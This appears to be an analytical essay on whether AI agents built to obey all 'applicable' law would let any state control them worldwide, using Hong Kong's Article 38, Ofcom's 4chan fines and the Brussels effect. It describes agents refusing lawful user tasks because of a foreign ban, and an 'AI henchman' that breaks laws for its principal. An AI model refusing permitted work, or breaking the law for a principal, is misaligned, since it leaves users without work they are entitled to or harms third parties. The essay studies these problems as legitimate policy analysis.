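# How States Could Use Broad Laws to Control AI Agents That Obey Every Applicable Law

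## Law-deferring AI agents and the meaning of "applicable law"

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person or organization, called its principal, by taking actions such as sending messages, buying goods, publishing pages or running code. A law-deferring agent refuses to break a law it has to follow, even when its principal orders it to. Several legal scholars and computer scientists want developers to build agents this way, and some AI companies already instruct their systems to comply with "applicable" law.

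Applicable law is the law that governs a given act. People mostly agree on which law that is within a single country, but they often disagree across borders, because a state can pass an extraterritorial law, which is written to govern conduct outside the state's territory and may cover people with no connection to that state. If an agent must obey every applicable law, and a law applies to all the conduct it is written to cover, then any state could change what the agent does all over the world by passing a statute. This strange result depends mostly on who decides that a law applies and by what test, and doesn't follow simply from an agent being law-deferring.

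### What law-following AI asks for

Legal scholars discuss the idea under the name "law-following AI". In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons, and require developers to design agents that rigorously meet those duties. They had in mind systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They conceded that this definition is too demanding for a statute, since an agent that could do most of those tasks would raise most of the same problems.

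Under the proposal, the agent refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). For example, an agent told to sell more of a product could follow that lawful order, but it could not use fraudulent advertising.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this design with what they call an AI henchman, a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. A henchman still obeys the law when getting caught would hurt its principal more than the offense would help, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It is modeled on the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who cares about law only because of the material consequences of breaking it. A law-following agent would instead behave like someone who accepts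 legal rules as obligations, an attitude that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view.

The two kinds of agent treat foreign statutes differently. A henchman asked to publish something that a distant state bans will check whether that state can punish its principal, find that it can't, and publish. Most people would do roughly the same. An agent that treats illegality as a reason to refuse, whatever the chance of punishment, will consider only whether the state's law applies.

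O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for designing AI agents to follow the law is strongest when the agents exercise government power. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacist withholds a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a US civil-rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff did not know the note was forged, and the state has immunity in this example. Lawsuits and prosecutions after the fact are already a weak check on officials, and they would be weaker still against software, which prison and disgrace do not deter. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to build the constraint in beforehand.

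They are much less sure about private uses. This matters because questions about which state's law applies arise mainly with commercial agents that one company offers to users in many countries. A government's agent that obeys its own country's constitution and criminal code raises few such questions.

### Why law rather than moral principles

AI researchers distinguish between intent-alignment, which means that an agent reliably does what its principal intends, and value-alignment, which adds ethical limits that the principal cannot override. The developer usually picks these limits, which is a problem because people disagree about ethics and nobody elected the developer. O'Keefe and colleagues recall the dispute in early 2024 over Google's Gemini image generator, which produced racially diverse pictures when asked for German soldiers of 1943. Many people took this as evidence that Google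 was building its employees' politics into its products.

Law looks like a better source of limits, and O'Keefe and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings, give four reasons:

- Legitimacy: democratically enacted laws have a better claim to constrain people than principles a company chose.
- Authoritativeness: law comes from a small set of recognized sources (constitutions, statutes, case law), and morality has no such list.
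- Precision: legal prohibitions tend to state what they require more clearly than moral ones do.
- Resolvability: when people disagree about what a law means or whether it applies, there are established processes for settling the matter.

These are good reasons within one legal system. It's much less clear that they apply to the law of a state that has no connection to the user or the company.

A foreign ban can be as precise as a domestic one, but legitimacy, authoritative sources and a way to settle disputes about meaning are harder to extend to foreign law. O'Keefe and colleagues make their legitimacy argument for "a republic", and they support it with features of the American one: a legislature whose chambers answer to different electorates, and courts that strike down unconstitutional laws. A Canadian cannot vote in a distant state's elections, and that state may not hold any. Each country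 has its own list of authoritative sources, and no shared list ranks one country's statutes above another's. A country's highest court settles disputes about what its law means, but when two countries' courts disagree about whose law governs an act, there is generally no court above both.

In a broader survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) review research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, a field they call legal alignment. They too derive its advantages primarily from the public legitimacy of law in democracies under the rule of law. So the main argument for making agents defer to law at all supports deferring to some laws and not others, and on its face it gives no reason to defer to a law merely because some state enacted it.

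### Which laws the proposal leaves open

O'Keefe and colleagues say they are uncertain which laws an agent should follow, and they do not ask it to obey every one. They think the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) matter much more than niche rules. For example, they consider it far more important that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They are also open to letting agents run some legal risk by taking actions that might turn out to be unlawful.

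The workshop participants reached a similar view from the literature on perfect enforcement. Legislatures write many rules assuming that officials will enforce them only some of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, where a shift from selective enforcement to comprehensive automated monitoring could give rarely enforced rules an effect that no legislator intended. The same applies to extraterritorial statutes, which often go unenforced abroad and would gain a force they have never had if an agent complied with all of them.

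Sorting laws by subject does not solve the foreign-law problem. A state can ban religious satire in its criminal code, attach a long prison sentence, and claim that the ban is central to its criminal law. Anyone who sorts laws this way must still decide whose definition of a core crime to use.

*Law-Following AI* ends with a research agenda of ten questions. The second is "Which laws should an LFAI be required to follow?", but none concerns foreign law. The article illustrates the danger with two fictional crimes, an extortion and a political assassination, and assumes in a footnote that all the relevant acts fall within US jurisdiction. That simplification was reasonable for the article's purpose, but it leaves out the hard part of defining "applicable" law.

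In the agenda's ninth question, O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar domestic problem, in which a single district court judge could change the interpretation of the law for every law-following agent at once. They expect that pressure on judges to use this power would grow with the stakes, and they suggest sending these disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. The problem has the same structure when a foreign legislature holds this power, except that there is no shared country from which to draw the panel.

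### The cartoon case and three kinds of jurisdiction

As a running example, suppose a user in Canada asks an agent run by a US company to post a cartoon satirizing a religious figure to the user's own website. Neither Canadian nor US law forbids this, but a distant state with no link to the user, the company or the website punishes such satire wherever anyone makes it. Should the agent post the cartoon?

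Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, its legal authority over people and events, into three kinds:

- Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make the state's law govern certain people or conduct. The distant state claims it over the Canadian user by passing a ban with worldwide reach.
- Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority of the state's courts to hear a case and bind the parties to the result. A court in the distant state might claim it by trying the user in absentia.
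- Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance, for example by arresting someone or seizing property. It normally stops at the state's own border, so the distant state's police cannot arrest the user in Canada unless Canada allows it.

The limit on enforcement provides most of a human publisher's protection. A publisher who never travels to the distant state and keeps no money there can ignore the question of prescriptive jurisdiction. But a law-deferring agent complies without compulsion, so before it acts it has to know whether that state's claim to govern the cartoon is valid.

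How might it find out? Kolt and colleagues list the facts that could connect an agent's action to a country, and they suggest starting from conflict of laws, the body of rules by which courts decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute that touches more than one. They do not choose among the options. In the cartoon case the options point in different directions:

| Connecting fact | Whose law it selects in the cartoon case |
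|---|---|
| Where the agent operates | Unclear: perhaps the United States or Canada, perhaps every country where people can open the website |
| Where the servers are | Whichever country houses the company's machines |
| Where the developer is | The United States, if the company built the agent itself |
| Where the deployer is (the business offering the agent) | The United States |
| Where the user is | Canada |
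| Where affected people are | Potentially any country with believers whom the cartoon offends |

Only two rows give the distant state a basis for applying its law. One depends on interpreting "operates" so broadly that a web page operates wherever someone can view it. The other depends on counting people in the distant state as affected because the cartoon insults their religion. Kolt and colleagues are right to include a test based on affected people, since it makes sense for an agent that defrauds pensioners in another country. But "affected" needs a definition that distinguishes losing one's savings from being offended by a cartoon one has to seek out, and people will disagree about where to draw that line.

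Kolt and colleagues name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates for deciding which jurisdiction's law applies, and observe that in practice the AI system itself will have to determine the jurisdiction for each action. The technical aids they mention include real-time geolocation, information about the user or deployer, contracts that name a governing law, databases of each jurisdiction's rules that the agent can query, and standing instructions in the system prompt (the text that a deployer gives a model before any user arrives). An agent can use these aids to learn that the user is in Canada, but not to establish that the user's location determines which law applies, because that is a legal choice somebody must make beforehand.

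In their survey, Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could follow the rules that would bind it if it were a human actor, whether or not those rules apply to AI systems. This is useful because most laws address people, but it doesn't specify where the hypothetical human is located, so it leaves open which jurisdiction's laws the agent should follow.

### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in hand, a critic of law-deferring agents can set out the problem as an argument:

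1. The agent obeys every applicable law.
2. A law applies to an action when the law's text says so.
3. Any state can write such a text cheaply.
4. The agent cannot, or may not, confine its obedience to that state's territory.

Conclusion: any state can shape the agent's behavior worldwide.

The distant state's ban in the cartoon case covers satire made anywhere. The ban therefore applies to the Canadian user's cartoon (premise 2), so the agent refuses to publish it (premise 1). The state doesn't have to sue, arrest or even contact anyone. The agent would refuse a user in Brazil or Kenya for the same reason.

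The conclusion is more secure for prohibitions than for commands. A law-following agent by definition refuses to break the law, and refusing always satisfies a ban. A statute that ordered agents to report satirists to the distant state's police would require an agent that acts against its own principal when the law demands it. O'Keefe and colleagues count a failure to act as a violation where the law imposes a duty to act, so their definition does not rule out such commands. But their proposal centers on refusal, which gives states the power to block agents' actions much more directly than the power to command them.

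Premise 2 is the most disputed, and most of the argument depends on it. In its favor, it is simple and keeps the agent from choosing which laws to follow. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems with that discretion could undermine the equal application of law and, in time, the rule of law itself. A developer who wants to avoid that may find a mechanical rule attractive: if a statute is written to cover "any person, anywhere", the agent treats it as applying to every person in every place.

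A statute's text shows what the legislature claimed to regulate, but not whether it had the authority to do so, which is the question of prescriptive jurisdiction. Courts don't apply a foreign statute just because its text says it covers the case. In a cross-border dispute, a court starts from its own country's conflict-of-laws rules to determine whether the foreign statute applies.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it intuitively appealing for an agent to resolve unclear law by predicting what a court would decide, but the prediction depends on which court the agent considers. A court in the distant state would presumably convict the Canadian user, while a court in Canada, on the facts supposed here, would not. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the method to an "Erie guess", in which a US federal court applying a state's law predicts how that state's highest court would rule on a question that precedent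 doesn't settle. The federal court makes that guess only after determining which state's law governs.

The proposal rejects premise 1 in its full form because it does not call for agents to obey every law, and Kolt and colleagues would have agents disregard laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Premise 1 therefore describes a simplified agent that these scholars do not recommend. The premise is still worth keeping because simplified agents are easy to build. A developer who only instructs an agent to "comply with applicable laws" has adopted premise 1 and left the agent to work out premise 2.

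Premise 4 contains two separable claims, one technical and one legal. The technical claim, "cannot," is that the agent has no means of obeying the ban for users in the distant state while ignoring it for users in Canada. This looks doubtful for any agent that knows where its user is, given the location data and country-by-country databases that Kolt and colleagues describe. But they also call for tests of whether AI systems determine jurisdiction accurately, so one shouldn't assume that the tools work well. The legal claim, "may not," is that the ban covers acts everywhere, so an agent that obeys it only inside the distant state's borders is breaking it. That is true only if the ban applies in Canada. Rejecting premise 2 therefore means rejecting the legal claim too, which leaves the critic with only the technical one.

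Few people would dispute premise 3 as it applies to drafting. A legislature can pass a sentence of text without police abroad, a treaty or a large market. Law-deferring agents make it easier to give that text some effect, since they can read statutes in ordinary language and nobody has to translate the rules into code. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage of legal alignment in the fact that its target updates "automatically" as legislatures enact, amend and repeal laws. In a democracy, this keeps agents aligned with the voters. The same feature would add the distant state's ban to the laws the agent follows, without any decision by the agent's developer.

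One practical obstacle is that the databases and tests behind these systems will need regular updating, according to the survey, and a small country's new statute may never be added. If so, the people who compile the databases are deciding which countries' laws apply, even if they don't see this as a legal decision.

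## What a state gains by legislating for the whole world

A legislature can write a law for the whole world with little effort (premise 3), but it needs a reason to do so. So far, states have usually had little to gain abroad from such laws, since foreigners mostly ignore laws that nobody can enforce against them. If AI agents complied automatically, states would gain more by passing these laws. Whether states would act on that incentive depends on how large it is and on what other states would do to them in return.

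In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model how far a government extends its technology rules. In their model, a government starts at home, where it has a monopoly on the use of force and local agencies can detect violations cheaply. It extends the rules abroad mainly when companies move their activities to another country to escape them. Even then, extraterritorial laws remain the exception.

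### Hong Kong's Article 38

In June 2020 China imposed a National Security Law on Hong Kong that punishes secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces. Article 38 applies the law to people who are not permanent residents of Hong Kong and who commit these offenses against it from elsewhere. Another article covers permanent residents, so together the two articles reach everyone on Earth. Cora Chan, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said the law's scope "exceeds the wildest of expectations" (Elegant, 2020).

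The breadth was probably deliberate. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong national security law's long-arm jurisdiction 'extraordinary and chilling'* points out that China's general criminal code already covered foreigners who commit crimes against the Chinese state abroad. But Article 8 of that code exempts acts that are legal where they take place, and Article 38 has no such exemption. China Daily (2025) defends Article 38 as protective jurisdiction, a principle of international law under which a state may prosecute foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security. States traditionally use it against spies and counterfeiters, and applying it to speeches and websites is far more contentious.

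Tian Feilong, a law professor in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that pursuing offenses under Article 38 could be difficult, and it has been. Inside Hong Kong, the authorities had arrested 394 people for suspected national-security offenses by early April 2026 and convicted 180 of them, according to official figures in the news-agency report *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (香港中通社, 2026). For people overseas, the police have had to rely on warrants and rewards. Kern, in *Timeline of Arrest Warrants and Bounties Issued for Overseas Hong Kongers*, counts 34 warrants with bounties between July 2023 and July 2025. The bounties in the first batch were HK$1 million (about US$128,000) each. The Japanese human rights group HRN (2023) attributes the bounties to the lack of legal means to enforce the warrants. Some democracies have suspended their extradition agreements with Hong Kong, but activists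 still run a risk if they travel to a country with a working agreement.

The authorities have instead gone after the people and assets the exiles left behind. By Kern's count, they have arrested, questioned or investigated at least 80 people in Hong Kong in connection with the warrants, mostly relatives and former associates. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026) reports that they canceled 13 passports and confiscated HK$800,000 from a former legislator living in Australia and his family. In February 2026 a court convicted Kwok Yin-sang, the 68-year-old father of an activist in Washington, of handling the funds of an "absconder" because he had tried to cancel an insurance policy he took out for her when she was two. He got eight months in prison, according to IPS Noticias' *Hong Kong* (2026).

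Article 38 has real power over people who have family, savings or a passport in Hong Kong, but very little over anyone else. HRN describes how Hong Kong's police demanded that Hong Kong Watch, a British campaign group, take down its UK-based website. The group kept it online. An agent that treated Article 38 as applicable wherever its text reached might well refuse to help a user in London, or anywhere else, build that website.

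### Ofcom's fines against 4chan

The UK has had similar trouble collecting money under a much narrower law. The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on online services that people in the UK use, wherever the provider is based, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Ofcom does not seek worldwide effect, and states in *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

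The UK's claim over 4chan, an American message board, rests on ties that the distant state in the cartoon case lacks. According to Ofcom's account in the court opinion excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan had claimed more than 20 million monthly visitors, over 7 percent of them in the UK, and used that percentage to sell advertising. But 4chan says it has no staff, servers or operations outside the United States.

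In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk of illegal content appearing on the site. In August it threatened a fine of £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to sixty days, which it imposed in October. In March 2026 it added £520,000, most of it for failing to check visitors' ages on a site that hosts pornography. City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine* reported that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded with a picture of a giant hamster. 4chan had not paid the earlier fines and indicated that it would not comply.

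Meanwhile 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the regulator's threats violated their constitutional rights. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom is close enough to the British government to share its immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts. He wrote that the plaintiffs wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*.

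The ruling left 4chan's protection from enforcement intact. Because 4chan has no assets abroad, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce any judgment. The opinion noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks were not part of the holding and are not binding, but they suggest that Ofcom won the lawsuit without getting any closer to collecting its fines. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes them approvingly and declares the dispute over "for all practical purposes", but he represents 4chan, and Ofcom had not withdrawn the fines.

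Like 4chan, most of the providers Ofcom has fined have not paid. By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. According to a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*), two providers had paid a total of £135,000, which is less than 2 percent of the money. To collect from a company with no British assets, Ofcom must identify people and property abroad and persuade a foreign court to recognize a British judgment.

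However, unpaid fines can give the wrong impression of how many companies comply. LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines* reports that in late October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said nine of the 11 companies had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the UK market. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports a slightly less favorable count from earlier that month, when she told MPs that three services were still available and unchanged.

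One likely reason for the higher compliance is that Ofcom can also ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to drop a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. The court can reach those companies even when it can't reach the website. But the effect is limited to the UK, and neither Ofcom nor the British courts can shut down a website globally, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine*. After an overseas suicide forum blocked visitors from the UK, Ofcom announced in July 2026 that the Act could achieve nothing more.

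### How states build enforcement power

Companies with money and staff in a country behave differently from 4chan. Meta, X and TikTok also objected to Ofcom's demands for information, but they challenged them in the High Court in London. They lost on 30 October 2026 and must now hand over large amounts of data about content moderation (LBC, *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). If a company with British assets refuses to pay a fine, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs.

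Some governments have passed laws that require foreign companies to put something, usually a person, within their reach:

- Turkey (2020): Social networks with more than a million daily users in the country must appoint a local representative. Penalties for refusing start with fines, proceed to an advertising ban and end with slowing the service by up to 90 percent.
- India (2021): Social media companies with more than five million registered users in the country must appoint three compliance and complaints officers who live there. One of them, the chief compliance officer, can be personally liable if the company neglects its legal duties.
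- Russia (2021): Foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in the country must open a branch, office or subsidiary there. The penalties include advertising bans and blocking.

Laws that require foreign companies to open a local office give the state local employees it can arrest. Governments defend these laws as a way to give citizens someone to complain to, which is a fair point about companies that otherwise ignore complaints. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed the Smart Voting app from their Russian stores on the first day of a parliamentary election, after Russian officials had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. The app came from the team of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny and recommended the candidate most likely to beat the ruling party in each district. Russia's requirement to open an office had not yet taken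 effect, but both companies already had employees in Moscow.

The Smart Voting removal applied to Russia, but a Brazilian judge has used the same kind of pressure to get a worldwide result. In 2020 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered Facebook to block the accounts of a dozen supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro. Facebook first blocked them only for users in Brazil. When Moraes insisted on a global block, Facebook gave in, saying that a local employee was threatened with criminal liability.

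X tried to escape this kind of pressure in August 2024 by closing its Brazilian office after Moraes, according to X, threatened to arrest its legal representative for failing to comply with orders to block accounts. He gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative, and when it didn't, he ordered the whole service suspended in Brazil. Anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the ban faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) a day. Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X. Closing the office had protected X's staff from arrest, but the company still wanted its Brazilian users. By October it had blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid its fines, and Moraes let it return.

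These methods all work only if a company would rather comply than leave, which usually takes a large market. Large states can also apply them to AI companies directly, and City AM reported that British ministers were already looking at extending the Online Safety Act to chatbots. Agents that obey automatically would therefore help states like the one in the cartoon case the most, because the company has no employees there to threaten and no market it would miss.

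### A payoff model

A simple formula shows how the incentive would change. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are made up. A state passes a worldwide law if

B × p − c − R > 0

where B is the benefit to the state if everyone in the world complies, p is the chance of compliance, c is the cost of legislating and R is the retaliation the state expects from others. Suppose B = 10, c = 1 and R = 2.

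| Chance of compliance (p) | Retaliation (R) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | −2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −1 |

The state loses by passing the law if foreigners ignore it almost completely, but gains 7 with full compliance. In that case, the law would be a mistake only if retaliation exceeded 9. The state can go from losing to gaining without becoming richer or stronger.

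The jump from 0.02 to 1 overstates the case made by the critic of law-deferring agents, though, because agents do only some of the world's publishing, buying and selling. If agents always comply and people comply 2 percent of the time, agents would have to carry out about 29 percent of the relevant conduct before overall compliance reached the break-even point of 0.3. That might happen quickly for some activities, such as running code or posting advertisements, and slowly for others. It is also doubtful that agents would always comply. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to consult lawyers in hard cases, and a Canadian lawyer would probably tell the agent to publish the cartoon.

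The formula also assumes that retaliation is the same whether or not anyone obeys the law. In practice, other governments have less reason to punish a state for a law that is widely ignored. If R falls to zero when p is 0.02, the payoff is still negative, at −0.8, but a small extra benefit would make it positive.

The extra benefit seems to come from a law's domestic effects. Under the formula, a state that expects almost no compliance abroad won't legislate for the world, but China did so with Article 38. It had domestic reasons, because the article frightens residents who talk to foreigners, exiles who want to see their parents again, and visitors. Similarly, a government that bans blasphemy everywhere may mostly want to please religious voters in its own country. If such domestic benefits are worth 3, the payoff rises from −2.8 to 0.2, and the state passes the law.

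States have already passed many broad laws for domestic reasons, so any compliance with them by AI agents abroad would be an added benefit that required no further legislative work.

### Would every state get a control point?

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states use economic networks to coerce others. Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because everyone wants to connect where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic to learn what its rivals are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut rivals off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

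Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European rules. Iran could not do the same to American banks. In their account, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using it, and few states have both.

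Companies that provide AI agents could become hubs of this kind, with users in many countries depending on a handful of developers. On Farrell and Newman's theory, the states where those companies are based, chiefly the United States and China, would gain the power. If agents automatically obeyed every applicable law, legislatures with no jurisdiction over the company could use the same chokepoint.

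So the answer is yes, but the control would be weaker than the kind Farrell and Newman describe. First, refusals let a state block activity but not monitor it, unless agents also obey commands to report their users. Second, the state would keep this power only as long as the developer allowed it. A developer embarrassed by a distant state's ban could change what its agents count as applicable law, and its home government could order it to, whereas Iran could not undo the American position in the payment system by asking SWIFT to change a setting. A state that used this power conspicuously might therefore lose it, which makes B smaller than it looks, though a state that blocked only things few people noticed might keep it for years.

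### Courts that compete for cases

There is some evidence that legal bodies extend their reach when doing so brings benefits, though it comes from courts, mostly in the United States. In "Forum Selling" (2016), the law professors Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly examine the effects of letting plaintiffs choose among many courts. Most judges don't want extra cases, but some do, because the cases bring prestige or business for local lawyers and hotels. Since plaintiffs choose the court, those judges have an incentive to favor plaintiffs.

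Klerman and Reilly's central case is the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. Its judges used procedure to attract patent owners, for example by making it hard for defendants to end a case before trial or transfer it elsewhere. In 2014 plaintiffs filed more than a quarter of all American patent suits there. Klerman and Reilly find similar behavior in bankruptcy courts, in arbitration over internet domain names and among English judges of the early modern period. They argue that the risk of such behavior helps explain why the US Constitution limits courts' jurisdiction over outsiders.

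The closest parallel between the judges and legislatures is that only a few need to take part. Only some judges wanted more patent cases, but they received a large share of them. Likewise, if obedient agents gave every legislature the same opportunity, one parliament could suppress a kind of speech worldwide even if most others had no interest in doing so.

The comparison is weaker on motive. A patent court benefits when a willing plaintiff files a case, whereas a legislature would benefit from agents' refusals and would need only the developer's cooperation. A legislature also has more to fear from other governments than a Texas judge does.

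The finding is more directly relevant to O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that one judge's ruling could redirect every law-following agent, because it suggests who would bring the case. An interest group that wanted agents to stop doing something would look for the most sympathetic judge in the country, and some judges would be glad to have such an important case. An order is also easier to get than a statute because nobody has to win a vote. The random panel that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge, and that choice is the source of the problem in Texas.

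### Retaliation, reciprocity and careless drafting

Retaliation is the most concrete reason to doubt that states would rush to legislate. The United States has recently shown that it will punish foreign officials for regulating speech. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considers responsible for censoring speech that US law protects. In December it imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped shape the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The United States had also sanctioned six Hong Kong officials in March 2025 for using the National Security Law "extraterritorially to intimidate, silence, and harass" activists (quoted by Human Rights Watch).

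The case of Moraes suggests that retaliation may not stop determined officials. In July 2025 the US Treasury froze any American assets he had and barred Americans from doing business with him, accusing him of censorship and arbitrary detention. He was also presiding over the prosecution of Bolsonaro, an ally of President Trump, on charges of plotting a coup. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September anyway, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December. The case is limited evidence, since speech regulation was only part of the quarrel. But Hong Kong's police also announced bounties on another group of exiles in July 2025, four months after the American sanctions over Hong Kong.

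However, these governments could all withstand a dispute with Washington, and nobody can count the smaller states that considered a worldwide law and decided against it. R would be much larger for a country that depends on American aid or trade, and small for one already under heavy sanctions, because there is little left to take away. This is troubling because the states with the least to lose from retaliation include some of the most repressive.

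Congress is considering another form of retaliation in two bills prompted by disputes like 4chan's, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. According to Byrne, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), they would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over censorship orders. But an American judgment against a foreign agency would face the same difficulty as Ofcom's fines, since it would mainly worry governments with property in the United States.

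Reciprocity might restrain states that retaliation doesn't. If the distant state can stop satire of its religion in Canada, then Canada can pass a law against religious persecution anywhere in the world, and agents will refuse to help the distant state's officials enforce their ban at home. A government that relies on agents for its own work would then have reason to want a general rule limiting every state's reach, including its own. Lancieri and colleagues describe how competition between regulators can produce tit-for-tat responses and push countries toward closing off their markets. Reciprocity works best between countries that depend on the same technology, because a government that uses only domestic agents, built to obey domestic law alone, would be safe from Canada's statute and free to keep its own.

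The last objection is that most broad laws aren't strategic. Criminal statutes commonly begin with "whoever" or "any person" because the drafters were thinking about their own country and saw no need to mention it. American courts presume that Congress legislates only for American territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Many of the laws that deliberately reach abroad are defensive, as Lancieri and colleagues show. For example, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act lets American authorities demand data from US-based companies wherever they store it, but Congress aimed to close a loophole, not to govern Europeans' conduct.

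This is a good objection to the prediction that legislatures will compete to control AI agents, and no legislature is yet known to have tried to do so through a worldwide ban. It is less reassuring for a user whose agent reads "any person" literally. When a careless drafter leaves out a territorial limit, courts usually supply one, but an agent that follows only the text would not.

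## The Brussels effect: setting global standards through market size

A state with a large enough market can change what companies do abroad. After the European Union required new phones sold there to charge through a USB-C port, Apple put USB-C in every iPhone from the iPhone 15 onward, as Lancieri and colleagues point out. It could have kept its Lightning port for the rest of the world. Canadians got the new port too, although the EU rule did not cover them.

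The Brussels effect occurs when market forces alone turn EU rules into global ones. The EU regulates its own market, and companies that want to sell there find it cheaper to follow the same rules elsewhere. The EU does not have to negotiate a treaty or threaten other governments. The law professor Anu Bradford named the effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same title.

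The Brussels effect is *de facto* when companies adopt the EU standard everywhere while other countries' laws stay the same, and *de jure* when other countries copy the EU's law. The first can lead to the second, because exporters that already meet the EU standard have a reason to lobby their own governments to impose it on their domestic competitors.

### Bradford's five conditions

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her article, Bradford sets out what a state needs before its rules spread this way:

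- Market size: Access to the market must be worth more to companies than the cost of adapting to its rules. An EU directive on recycling old cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
- Regulatory capacity: The state needs officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them, especially by shutting them out of the market.
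- Strict standards: The state must want stricter rules than other states do. A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere.
- Inelastic targets: Whatever the state regulates must be unable to move away easily. Consumers mostly stay where they live, but a European tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centers.
- Non-divisibility: Companies must find it impossible, illegal or too expensive to follow different rules in different places. In 2001 the EU blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after American authorities had cleared it. They couldn't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision stopped the merger worldwide.

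Without non-divisibility, companies obey EU rules only in Europe. For example, a company can easily give its German workers long vacations and its American workers short ones.

The GDPR meets the other four conditions fairly easily. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and few large internet companies would give them up. Its regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Its rules are stricter than those of the United States, which has no general federal privacy statute. Companies can't avoid the GDPR by moving their servers, because it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

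Non-divisibility is less clear. Bradford reported that Google had trouble isolating its European data collection and so adjusted its global operations to European standards, but she warned that new technology could remove such difficulties. Companies can sometimes separate their users just by changing contracts. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from terms with its Irish subsidiary to terms with its American parent, so the GDPR would not cover them. Microsoft instead extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide.

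The evidence of a de jure effect is stronger. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites China's 2021 privacy law, which gives citizens similar protections against private companies (though not against the state), and California's data-protection laws.

### The 2022 forecast for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung asked whether the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would spread in the same way. In their model, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a separate version for other countries.

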